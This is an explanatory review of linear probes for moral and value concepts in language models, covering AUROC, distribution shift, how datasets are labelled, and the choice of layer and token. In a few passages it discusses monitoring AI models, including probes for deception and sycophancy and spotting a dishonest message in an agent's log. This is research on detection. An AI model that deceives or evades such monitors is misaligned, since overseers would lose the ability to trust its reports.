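# Testing whether probes for values and norms in language models work on new kinds of data

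## What a probe is and what it means for one to generalise

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a concept from a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on its way to an output. The concept may be grammatical, such as whether a word is a noun, or value-relevant, meaning that it concerns what is good, right, permitted or preferred. Fairness, harm, social norms and honesty are value-relevant concepts. A probe generalises when it still detects its concept in data unlike its training data. Probes for moral wrongness or harmfulness often score close to 100% on new items from the benchmark they were trained on, but a good deal lower on other data.

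That gap matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. People can label a few thousand short descriptions of conduct as fair or unfair, but a developer would want a reading of fairness in the situations an AI agent will meet over months of work, which people cannot label in advance. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying model internals, list behaviour in unfamiliar situations among the things developers do not yet understand. Developers typically have one AI model watch another's actions and written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening, which is one reason to look for evidence other than visible reasoning.

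### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector, partly by using information from other tokens. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so a sentence of twenty tokens produces 640 activations.

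A probe for a whole text usually needs one vector per text. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses the activation at the last token, because by that point the model has processed everything before it. Most probing relies on a working assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A direction can involve all 4,096 numbers in the vector at once, so no single number needs to mean "unfair" on its own.

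### The linear probe

A linear probe turns an activation x into a single score:

score = w·x + b

Here w is a vector of weights with the same length as x, and b is a single number. The product w·x is the sum of each number in x multiplied by its matching weight. If activations had only two numbers, with w = (1.0, −0.5) and b = −0.2, a text with the activation (2.0, −0.6) would score 2.0 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 2.1. The probe classifies the concept as present if the score is above zero. During training, w and b are chosen so that the scores of labelled examples fall on the correct side of zero, while the language model itself stays fixed.

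The weight vector w is the probe's direction, and it alone determines which of two texts scores higher. The number b sets the threshold that separates "present" from "absent". Changing b moves every score by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. The activations that score exactly zero form a flat boundary at right angles to w. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) uses this fact to study how moral concepts relate to one another, by comparing the weight vectors of separately trained probes.

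Some methods produce a direction but no threshold. Yu and colleagues start from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they collect short scenarios, average the activations, subtract the average for a set of contrasting scenarios, and rescale the difference to length one. This gives a direction v, and v·x is the score for any new text. They don't need a threshold b because they only test whether one group of texts scores higher than another.

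### Early probes, and the first ones for morality

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to 2015, when Arne Köhn and, separately, Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word vectors to predict properties such as grammatical category. The name came a year later from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who studied image classifiers. They fitted a linear classifier to the features at each layer and likened these probes to thermometers, which take measurements at many places without disturbing what they measure. In ResNet-50, an image network, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block of layers. Later layers cannot contain more information about the picture than the picture itself, so the error must have fallen because the information became easier for a linear classifier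 to use. A probe's score should therefore be read as a measure of how accessible a distinction is at one place in the model.

*Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021) reported the first moral direction in a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The researchers used BERT, now a historical model. They put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into question templates ("Should I lie?"), averaged the sentence vectors over the templates, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of vectors varies most. That line accounted for 25.64% of the variation. They took it as the moral direction m and scored any new phrase, with vector u, by the product u·m. The scores correlated with people's answers in two user studies. The direction depends partly on the choice of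 verbs, since the researchers had picked sets of positive, neutral and negative actions from earlier findings. They warned that BERT had learned mainly from English books and Wikipedia, so the direction reflects the norms of the people who wrote those texts and is no guide to what is actually right.

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to chat models such as Llama 2, also superseded since, and extracted directions for honesty, morality, utility and power-seeking, among others. They also added directions to the models' activations to see whether the models' behaviour changed, a practice now known as steering. Yu and colleagues write the operation as h′ = h + αv, where h is the activation, v the direction, and α a number that sets the strength and sign of the change.

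### Scoring a ranking: AUROC

Researchers studying generalisation most often score probes by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. The following example uses six invented sentences and their scores from an imaginary probe for moral wrongness.

| Sentence | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
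| He kept the wallet he found on the train. | wrong | 2.1 |
| She told her brother's secret at dinner. | wrong | 0.8 |
| He let a colleague take the blame for his mistake. | wrong | −0.3 |
| He killed the weeds along the fence. | acceptable | 0.4 |
| She returned the library book on Monday. | acceptable | −1.0 |
| He cooked soup for his neighbour. | acceptable | −1.9 |

Three wrong and three acceptable sentences make nine pairs. The sentences about the wallet and the secret each score higher than all three acceptable sentences, which gives six correctly ordered pairs. The sentence about the colleague scores higher than the ones about the library book and the soup but lower than the one about the weeds. Eight of the nine pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A tie would count as half a correct pair. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that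 the probe tends to score acceptable sentences higher than wrong ones.

Accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the threshold. With a threshold of zero, the probe misses the sentence about the colleague and wrongly flags the one about the weeds, so it gets four of the six sentences right. With a threshold of 0.5, it gets five right. The AUROC is 0.89 in both cases. A fall in accuracy on new data may therefore come from a bad direction or only from a misplaced threshold.

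### The same data and different data

Researchers usually split a benchmark at random, train the probe on one part and test it on the rest. This is an in-distribution test, meaning that the test items are new to the probe but come from the same process as the training items. The same people wrote both sets, under the same instructions and in the same format. If those writers tended to use violent verbs for wrong actions and domestic verbs for acceptable ones, both sets will contain that pattern, and a probe that relies on the verbs will do well on both.

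In a harder test, the probe learns from one dataset (the source) and is evaluated on another (the target). Any systematic difference between the two is a distribution shift. The datasets may differ in topic (family life and business), wording, or register (tidy one-line scenarios and angry forum posts), and often differ in several of these at once. Yu and colleagues set up this kind of shift when they built their directions from scenarios derived from a psychological questionnaire and then scored Reddit posts that human annotators had labelled for the same five foundations. They used the Reddit labels only afterwards, to group the posts and check whether, for example, those labelled for fairness scored higher on the fairness direction than the others did.

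### What a good score is evidence for

If a probe for wrongness reaches an AUROC of 0.99 on held-out items from its benchmark, this shows only that some feature of the activations separates the texts labelled wrong in that benchmark from those labelled acceptable. Even this assumes that the probe lacks the capacity to learn the task by itself. The feature may be wrongness, but it may also be violence, illegality or a handful of verbs, if those correlate with the label in these data. As Belinkov points out, a probing result depends on the probe, the model and the data used for each.

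Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a short proof that AUROC cannot distinguish a score that tracks only the concept from one that also tracks a nuisance, meaning some other attribute that may accompany the concept. Let T be 1 when the concept is present in a text and 0 when it is absent, and let N do the same for the nuisance. Compare the scores s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN, where 0 < α < 1. Under s₂, every text with the concept scores at least 1, and every text without it scores at most α. Both scores therefore rank every text with the concept above every text without it, so both have an AUROC of 1, although s₂ also changes with the nuisance. For example, if T is wrongness, N is violence and α = 0.5, then s₂ is 1.5 for a violent wrong, 1 for a non-violent wrong, 0.5 for an acceptable but violent act, and 0 for an acceptable non-violent act.

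Real probes show the same mixture. In one experiment, Klein trained probes on the model Qwen2.5-7B to detect restaurant reviewers' opinions of the service, using reviews in which the opinions of service and food agreed 90% of the time. Klein then took the probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best and compared their scores on reviews before and after the remarks about food were edited. The edit moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the average gap between good-service and bad-service reviews. When the two opinions were unrelated in the training data, the edit moved the near-best probes' scores by only 2% to 28% of that gap. These probes were trained on sentiment rather than morality, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

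Testing a probe under distribution shift adds evidence because a shift can break up such pairings. If violent verbs accompany wrongness in the source data but not in the target data, a probe that detects only the verbs should fall to about 0.5 on the target, while a probe that detects wrongness should still score well. The strength of this evidence depends on which rival explanations the test could have exposed. If crowdworkers wrote both the source and target sentences to similar instructions, the test can expose few of them, even if every target sentence is new to the probe. It can expose more if the target data are court judgments or an agent's work logs instead.

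Passing the check still doesn't prove that a probe measures its concept, as s₂ shows. The AUROC of s₂ stays at 1 however the four combinations of violence and wrongness are mixed, even if every wrong act is peaceful and every acceptable one is violent. The flaw appears only when the nuisance goes outside the range covered by the source data. If N is the amount of violence instead of a yes or no, a history book's account of a battle with N = 3 scores 1.5, which is higher than the score for a non-violent wrong. A researcher who thinks of violence as a possible nuisance can test for this, but nobody can test for every nuisance, so Klein treats a passed check as necessary but never sufficient evidence.

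A probe's ability to decode a feature does not imply that the model relies on it, as Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. This would be true even of a probe that tracked its concept perfectly. Belinkov describes experiments in which Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed from a model's activations the directions that probes had found for properties such as parts of speech. Removing a property that probes decoded accurately did not reliably cause a large loss in the model's ability to predict words. Zou and colleagues likewise treat accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data as a measure of the strength of a correlation, and say that a causal claim needs an intervention such as steering.

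Value-relevant concepts pose a further difficulty that changing the text won't remove. A probe that tracks wrongness and a probe that tracks what most English-speaking annotators disapprove of will agree on almost any dataset that such annotators have labelled. To tell the two apart, researchers need labels from a different source, or cases where they have reason to think the annotators are mistaken.

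## Deciding which value concept to detect and how to label it

A probe learns whatever separates its positive examples from its negative ones, so the labels determine what it can detect. Researchers use "value probe" and similar terms for at least four targets: whether a text concerns morality at all, which value it invokes, whether the act it describes is right or wrong, and what the language model itself prefers. A probe that works well for one of these targets can fail on another.

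### One sentence, four labels

Take the sentence "She told her brother's secret at dinner" and two variants of it.

| Target | She told her brother's secret at dinner. | She kept her brother's secret at dinner. | She passed her brother the salt at dinner. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral topic | yes | yes | no |
| Value invoked | loyalty | loyalty | none |
| Verdict | wrong | acceptable | acceptable |
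| Model's preference | not in the text | not in the text | not in the text |

For the moral topic, the negative examples are neutral sentences. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained probes on 240 pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". The moral examples also include good deeds. *Output Dilution* (2026), which uses the same dataset, gives the moral example "Offering shelter to someone stranded in a storm, everyone helped". Its neutral partner, about offering directions to someone lost in a new city, also describes a kindness, so even this simple label depends on which kindnesses the dataset's makers counted as moral.

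A probe for one particular value needs negative examples about other values, not just neutral sentences. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* trains six probes, one per moral foundation, each against neutral sentences. A "fairness" probe trained this way can score well by detecting moral topics in general. The six probes' weight vectors do partly overlap, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26 (1 means the same direction, 0 means right angles), compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. *BACH-V* (2026) tests for this problem by applying each value's probe to the sentences written for every value, and counts a probe as valid only if it scores its own value's sentences clearly higher than the rest.

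For the verdict, both texts should invoke the same value, as "told" and "kept" do. But wrong acts, like unwise, rude and clumsy ones, fall short of some standard. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, compared moral judgments with judgments of prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence in 14 models. In each model they had located ten attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that changed the model's answers to moral prompts. These heads accounted for about the same share of the effect on the other kinds of judgment, with a ratio of 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it did not. This result concerns heads, not probes, but it makes it likely that a probe trained only on right and wrong acts will respond to good and bad conduct of any kind. The models did hold information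 about which standard was at stake, since they favoured the human annotators' answer 81% to 92% of the time when asked what a phrase was "a matter of".

The model's own preference has to be inferred from its behaviour, because a model may represent telling a secret as wrong and still tell it. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) gives models 242 questionnaire items in 625 contexts and combines the answer probabilities into a profile of ten values. Some papers, including *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025), also call this kind of questioning "value probing", although it involves no classifier on activations. Behaviour also depends on the prompt, and *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) distinguishes a model's intrinsic values from those a prompt tells it to express.

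"Value" also has an unrelated meaning in reinforcement learning, which is expected reward. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) finds a "value axis" in Qwen3-8B that tracks how likely the model's current strategy is to succeed. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) describes a "value probe" that predicts whether a chain of reasoning will end in a correct answer. Either could give a high score to a fraud that is succeeding.

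### Schemes for naming values

Most work on which value a text invokes uses one of two lists from psychology. Shalom Schwartz's theory treats values as motivational goals and arranges ten of them in a circle, with compatible goals side by side and competing ones opposite. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, summarise them in four groups:

- Openness to change: self-direction (thinking and acting for oneself), stimulation (seeking out what is new and exciting) and hedonism (enjoying oneself).
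- Self-enhancement: achievement (succeeding by being good at something) and power (having status and being in control).
- Conservation: security (keeping life safe and stable), conformity (holding back from what social norms forbid) and tradition (honouring customs handed down from the past).
- Self-transcendence: benevolence (caring for the people one is close to) and universalism (caring for everyone, and for nature).

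One of their items, translated from Russian, says roughly that people have to study and gain knowledge on their own, and is labelled self-direction. Two language models set the labels, and two people then labelled each text independently. The label records which value the text expresses, not whether that value is good or bad. Several Schwartz values, such as hedonism and achievement, have little to do with morality, so a set of Schwartz probes can't replace a moral-topic probe.

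Moral Foundations Theory, the other list, covers only moral concerns. Its later versions add liberty as a sixth foundation. In the dataset behind *Output Dilution*, "The manager promoted the most qualified candidate despite personal ties" is a fairness item. A language model wrote candidate pairs from hand-written examples for each foundation, and a language model also helped filter the pairs.

### Datasets of verdicts and norms

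*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ETHICS dataset, which has more than 130,000 examples in five parts whose labels mean different things. Only the commonsense labels mark whether the narrator clearly should not have acted as described; "I broke into a building" is labelled wrong. The justice labels mark whether a reason for treating someone differently, or a claim about what someone deserves, is reasonable. The deontology labels do the same for excuses and duties, for instance whether "the dog was walked 30 minutes ago" excuses someone from walking it now. The virtue labels mark whether a trait such as "rude" fits a character, and the utilitarianism labels show which of two experiences is more pleasant. A probe trained on all five parts together therefore has no single concept to learn. Crowd workers wrote most of the examples and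 other workers relabelled them, while the longer commonsense stories come from Reddit, with users' votes as labels.

For *Moral Stories*, Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers write 12,000 seven-sentence stories. Each story has a norm, a situation, an intention, two actions that fulfil the intention, and a consequence for each action. One action follows the norm and the other breaks it. In one story the norm is to keep pets on a leash, and James wants to tire out his border collie. He either walks her on the leash for an hour or lets her run loose, in which case she jumps on a pedestrian. The labels come from the writers, who wrote each action either to follow the norm or to break it. Writers tended to give bad actions bad consequences. A classifier given only the action was right 79% to 84% of the time, but one also given the consequence reached 98% or 99%. A probe trained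 on whole stories may therefore detect unhappy endings instead of broken norms, so researchers should use the action without its consequence.

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) contains 292,000 "rules of thumb", such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am", which crowd workers wrote about 104,000 everyday situations. Workers also labelled the rules on 12 dimensions. Some of these labels suit a moral-topic probe (whether the rule concerns morality, social norms or advice), some suit a probe for moral foundations, and some suit a verdict probe (how good or bad the action is). A verdict probe should receive only the action, "running a blender at 5am", because the full rule already contains the word "rude". The situations often have no single verdict. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", the rules include that injuring people is unacceptable and that wanting revenge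 is OK.

### Why the labels are less certain than labels for facts

A researcher building a probe of factual truth can look up each country's capital in an atlas, but labels for values depend on people's judgments, which differ. In the Schwartz study, both human annotators confirmed the reference label for 611 of the 1,000 texts, only one did for 339, and neither did for 50. Agreement on ordinary text would probably be lower, because these were comparatively clear cases. Chetvergov and colleagues chose them from the high-scoring texts among the 14,516 on which two language models agreed, out of 43,165 that both models had labelled.

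Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked to label. Five annotators rated phrases that Liga and colleagues wrote. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.977 on which version of a phrase was better but 0.738 on what kind of standard it involved. People may find it easier to see that an act is bad than to say which value it violates.

The disagreement is partly systematic. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, asked 1,079 Americans to rate how strongly social media posts expressed each of 19 values from a refined version of Schwartz's list. Everyone who rated a post saying that not all disabilities are visible saw concern for others in it, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. Across 5,211 posts, the average rank correlation between two raters was only 0.201. This measure understates agreement, because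 most ratings were zero and a small change could reorder many values. Still, for 8 of the 19 values, how strongly raters held the value themselves predicted whether they saw it in a post. Averaging ratings doesn't remove a bias that most raters share.

However, a classifier can agree with individual raters more than they agree with each other. GPT-4o agreed with them less than that at first (0.165), but more after training on the posts with the most consensus (0.294). A classifier can learn what people's judgments have in common without copying any one person's quirks. It makes sense to keep every annotator's label and to report a probe's scores separately for items the annotators agreed on and items they disputed.

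For ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues discarded scenarios with low agreement and kept Reddit stories only if at least 95% of voters agreed. This makes the labels more reliable, but a probe that scores well on them has been tested only on easy cases. The annotators came from the United States, Canada and Britain. Indian annotators matched 93.9% of the commonsense labels, but those items had been chosen to be uncontroversial. Norms about greetings differ more between cultures. Forbes and colleagues, whose labels reflect English-speaking North America, give the example of kissing someone on the cheek. A probe trained on such labels may treat a local custom as a general norm.

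Language models add their own bias when they write or label the texts. The moral and neutral sentences in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* come from a pool that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote. A probe trained on them may learn how Claude makes a sentence sound neutral, and testing it on held-out sentences from the same pool can't reveal this. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) trained probes on labels from another language model, which divided 100 points among five ethical theories for each step of a model's reasoning. Human annotators checked a small sample, and the average cosine similarity between their scores and the labelling model's was 0.859. Cosine similarity is a lenient measure here. If the labelling model gives 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 points, an annotator who gives every theory 20 points without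 reading the text still reaches 0.82. A test set that people wrote and labelled without seeing the model's answers would be a safer check.

### Building minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two texts that differ only in what changes the label. Liga and colleagues wrote phrases such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". The two versions differ in one to three tokens and have the same length, so a probe can't infer the label from topic or length. Five annotators judged the pairs without knowing which kind of standard each was meant to involve. Liga and colleagues kept a pair if at least four annotators chose the intended version as better, at least four saw the intended kind of standard, and the ratings of how moral it was met a further limit. Of the 242 pairs, 227 passed. In the other 15, a second standard seemed as relevant as the intended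 one.

If the two versions of a sentence differ only in "betrayed" and "greeted", a probe can tell them apart just by recognising the loaded verb. Reblitz-Richardson therefore built a second set of 200 pairs that keep the main verb and change a milder word. For example, one version reads "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today", and the other replaces "protect" with "humiliate". The rules for this set banned 47 strongly loaded words, such as "murder", and required the two versions to share at least 60% of their content words. A classifier that used only individual words still reached 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Both versions of a pair should go into the same part of the train–test split, and some test pairs should use contrast words that never occur in training.

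Some of these pairs are better suited to ranking two acts than to labeling either one right or wrong. Giving the last loaf of bread to a hungry stranger is better than giving it to a wealthy one, but giving it to the wealthy stranger is hardly wrong. Such a pair can help to find a probe's direction, but setting the threshold between right and wrong requires examples that people judge one at a time.

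### Varying the concept and its confound separately

Minimal pairs keep the surrounding wording the same. A 2×2 design also controls for a confound, which Klein calls a nuisance, by including every combination of the confound and the concept. Unhappiness is a likely confound for wrongness, because wrong acts often upset people. The following grid varies wrongness and unhappiness by changing one word for each.

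| | Happy ending | Unhappy ending |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The dentist charged him for the filling she skipped, and he left smiling. | The dentist charged him for the filling she skipped, and he left crying. |
| Acceptable | The dentist charged him for the filling she finished, and he left smiling. | The dentist charged him for the filling she finished, and he left crying. |

Suppose a probe for wrongness gives the wrong sentences scores of 0.6 with a happy ending and 1.8 with an unhappy one, and gives the acceptable sentences −1.4 and −0.2. The wrong sentences average 1.2 and the acceptable ones −0.8, so wrongness raises the score by 2.0. The unhappy endings average 0.8 and the happy ones −0.4, so unhappiness raises it by 1.2. The AUROC is 1 because both wrong sentences score above both acceptable ones, yet the ending accounts for more than a third of the 3.2 gap between the wrong sentence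 with an unhappy ending and the acceptable sentence with a happy one. If a benchmark contained only those two kinds of sentence, researchers would see the gap of 3.2 but could not tell how much of it came from wrongness and how much from the ending.

The same grid improves training data. If all four cells contain equal numbers of texts, the ending doesn't predict the verdict, so a probe can't learn to identify the verdict from the ending alone.

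In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) used a larger grid to separate moral from grammatical goodness. They took 17 acts, from very immoral to very moral, and wrote each in four versions with increasing numbers of errors, down to "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes". People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05), which confirmed that the design had separated the two, but the ratings of the model Qwen2.5 7B correlated at 0.46. The model gave well-formed sentences lower grammar ratings when they described immoral acts, while its moral ratings hardly depended on grammar. This effect would not have been visible in a dataset with only clean sentences about good acts and garbled ones about bad acts.

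Each additional two-way confound doubles the number of cells, so controlling for three takes 16 kinds of sentence. Researchers therefore have to choose the most likely confounds. For a verdict probe, good candidates besides unhappiness are violence, illegality, and whether an act is wrong because it breaks a rule or because of its consequences.

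## Collecting activations and fitting the probe

A researcher runs each labelled text through the language model, saves some of the activations, and fits w and b to them. This involves choosing a model, a layer, a set of tokens, a scaling and a fitting method. Some of these choices barely affect the score on held-out source data but affect it considerably on other data. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found this for layers and tokens in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, where they trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answers were reliable.

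### Model and layer

A probe can only find what the model represents. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained truth probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated versions of the same statements. The probes beat chance on none of the topics in Llama 2 7B, on four in Llama 3.1 8B, and on all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. In the more capable models, the four fitting methods tested gave nearly the same results. A probe can beat chance without being very accurate, but success in one model is clearly weak evidence that a probe will work in a less capable one.

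The layer can matter just as much. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 1,116 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them false. From layer 4 onward, the probes were near-perfect on held-out statements of the same form. But on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was close to 0, so the probes ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. They ranked the negated statements correctly only from the middle layers onward.

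An AUROC near 0 means that the probe detects something closely tied to the label, but with the sign reversed. That something may be a close association between the terms in a statement, a possibility Marks and Tegmark (2023) discuss in *The Geometry of Truth*. For example, Paris is closely associated with France, so "Paris is in France" is true and "Paris is not in France" is false. Poulis and colleagues compared a direction whose meaning flips under negation with one whose meaning stays the same. At layer 7, the flipping direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the stable one about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about 33% each, and by layer 16 the stable direction explained more. These experiments covered facts and arithmetic, but a verdict probe trained only on sentences like "He stole the bike" could fail in the same way on "He did not steal the bike".

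Stacey and colleagues also found that middle layers transfer best. They scored their probes, small neural networks, using a ratio where 0 is chance and 1 is the best possible score. On familiar data, middle-layer probes scored 0.58 and last-layer probes scored 0.52. When the probes were trained on a different task from the one they were tested on, the scores were 0.25 and −0.05.

The best middle layer can vary by concept. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) chose layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data for testing. They chose layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and 20 for high-stakes situations. They suggest that more complex concepts become readable in later layers, so a good layer for truth may be too early for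 fairness.

### Choosing the layer without target labels

A researcher who tests every layer on the target data and reports the best one is using labels that a developer deploying the probe would not have. In the negation study, layers 4 and 16 look equally good on the source data, and the researcher needs target labels to see that layer 4 fails. Using those labels to pick layer 16 means the experiment no longer tests what can be learned from the source alone.

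Picking the layer with the best test score also overstates how well the probe works. Suppose all 32 layers have a true target AUROC of 0.70, and a small test set adds independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.04. The best layer will then score about 0.78 on average. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar errors, so the real inflation would be smaller, but the best layer's score would still be too high on average.

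*DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) followed a better rule for choosing the layer. It used the best layer in each case for results within one dataset, but fixed layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B for every transfer test, because tuning the layer on the target would defeat the purpose of the test. The researchers trained detectors to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, and tested each detector on question sets it had not been trained on. Most transfer AUROCs were between 0.72 and 0.88 when the detector was given only the question. However, their comparison of layers, which peaked around layer 20, used WebQuestions, one of the four transfer datasets. If that comparison guided the choice of layer 19, the tests on WebQuestions were not fully blind.

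Another common method picks the layer with the highest ratio of between-class to within-class variance:

R = (‖μ₁ − μ‖² + ‖μ₀ − μ‖²) / (V₁ + V₀)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of the positive and negative texts, μ is the overall average, and V₁ and V₀ are the variances within each class. Computing the ratio requires labels, though not a probe, so the same rule applies. Bao and colleagues computed it on data that included negated statements, which they also used as their test case.

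Cross-validation on the source data avoids using the target to choose a layer, but several layers may score almost equally well. For deception, Bajwa and Poesio found AUROCs of at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20. Researchers can instead fix a depth in advance. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) used a layer about 44% of the way through each of three models. Researchers could also choose the layer on a second shifted dataset, such as negated sentences, and leave the real target, such as court judgments, untouched until the end. Publishing target scores for all layers is still useful, as long as the headline result comes from the layer chosen beforehand.

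### Last token, average or every token

Many probes use only the last token's activation, which can carry information from the whole text but also reflects the token itself. When Marks and Tegmark used the last word of each statement, the activations sometimes clustered by word, with statements ending in "China" grouped together whether true or false, so they used the full stop instead. If the source texts end in full stops and the target texts end in hashtags, a last-token probe's inputs will shift for reasons unrelated to the concept.

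Averaging activations over tokens means the probe doesn't depend on one position. For a linear probe, scoring the average activation gives the same result as scoring every token and averaging the scores, and the token scores also show which passages contributed most. Training on every token separately is different, because each token gets its text's label. A word like "the" then counts as an example of wrongness whenever it occurs in a sentence about a wrong act.

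The best choice of tokens to probe depends on where in the text the evidence lies. The stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it, and when Bajwa and Poesio tested high-stakes probes on real conversations, logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.774 with activations averaged across tokens and about 0.69 with the last token. Last-token probes did better for sycophancy because the replies followed a template and differed mainly in their final words. Max pooling, which takes the largest value in each activation dimension across the tokens, has also had mixed results. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), it worked best for social and governance topics but not for environmental ones, and Sadeghi and Becker found it worse than the last token for truthfulness and sentiment.

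A method of combining token scores that worked on the source data can fail when text length changes. Suppose an agent's log has 2,000 tokens, 20 of which form a dishonest message. If those 20 tokens score 3 and the rest score −1, the log averages −0.96, compared with −1 for a completely honest log. Scoring each message separately and keeping the highest score would expose the dishonest message, but longer logs would produce more false alarms.

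The researcher also has to decide which tokens to leave out. Bajwa and Poesio's deception data included instructions to be honest or deceptive, so they used only tokens from the model's reply. Otherwise the probe could have found the label in the instructions.

Adding text around an example can also change the probe's direction. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. In early and middle layers, the resulting directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to those from the bare statements. Changing the final colon to a full stop made little difference, so the last token's identity doesn't explain this. A value probe trained on bare sentences may therefore need retesting before use on the same sentences inside a chat prompt.

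### Standardising

Some of the numbers in an activation vary much more than others. Standardising subtracts each number's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so they all vary on the same scale. The means and standard deviations should come from the source training data and stay fixed.

Recomputing the means and standard deviations on the target data changes the probe, even though it requires no labels. Using the target's means has the same effect as changing b, so it can improve or worsen the threshold but leaves the AUROC unchanged. Using the target's standard deviations changes the probe's direction and therefore how it ranks examples. Either may be a sensible way to adapt a probe, but the result no longer describes a probe built only from source data.

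### Three ways to fit a linear probe

The simplest method is the difference of means, which Yu and colleagues used for their moral directions:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects this difference for variation among texts with the same label:

w = C⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

C is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how pairs vary together. Multiplying by its inverse uses one number to cancel noise in another. For both methods, b = −w·(μ₁ + μ₀)/2 puts the threshold halfway between the two averages.

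Logistic regression has no such formula. It converts each score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)), and searches for the w and b that minimise

−Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

The label yᵢ is 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one. The first part penalises confident mistakes, and the second penalises large weights.

The following toy example has eight texts, each with an activation of two numbers. The first number, x₁, rises with both wrongness and violence. The second, x₂, is a noisy measure of violence.

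| Label | Activation (x₁, x₂) | Difference of means: 2x₁ | LDA: 5x₁ − 4x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | (3, 2) | 6 | 7 |
| wrong | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| wrong | (1, −1) | 2 | 9 |
| wrong | (−1, −2) | −2 | 3 |
| acceptable | (1, 2) | 2 | −3 |
| acceptable | (−1, 1) | −2 | −9 |
| acceptable | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| acceptable | (−3, −2) | −6 | −7 |

The wrong texts average (1, 0) and the acceptable ones (−1, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0), which ignores x₂. For LDA, subtract each class's average from its members. Both classes leave the same deviations: (2, 2), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (−2, −2). The average square is 2 for the first number and 2.5 for the second, and the average product is 2. This gives

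C = [2, 2; 2, 2.5] and C⁻¹ = [2.5, −2; −2, 2],

with a semicolon between the rows. Multiplying C⁻¹ by (2, 0) gives w = (5, −4). In both cases b is 0.

LDA separates the classes perfectly, while the difference of means has an AUROC of 13/16, or 0.81. This is because only LDA subtracts the violence, as the acceptable but violent text at (1, 2) shows.

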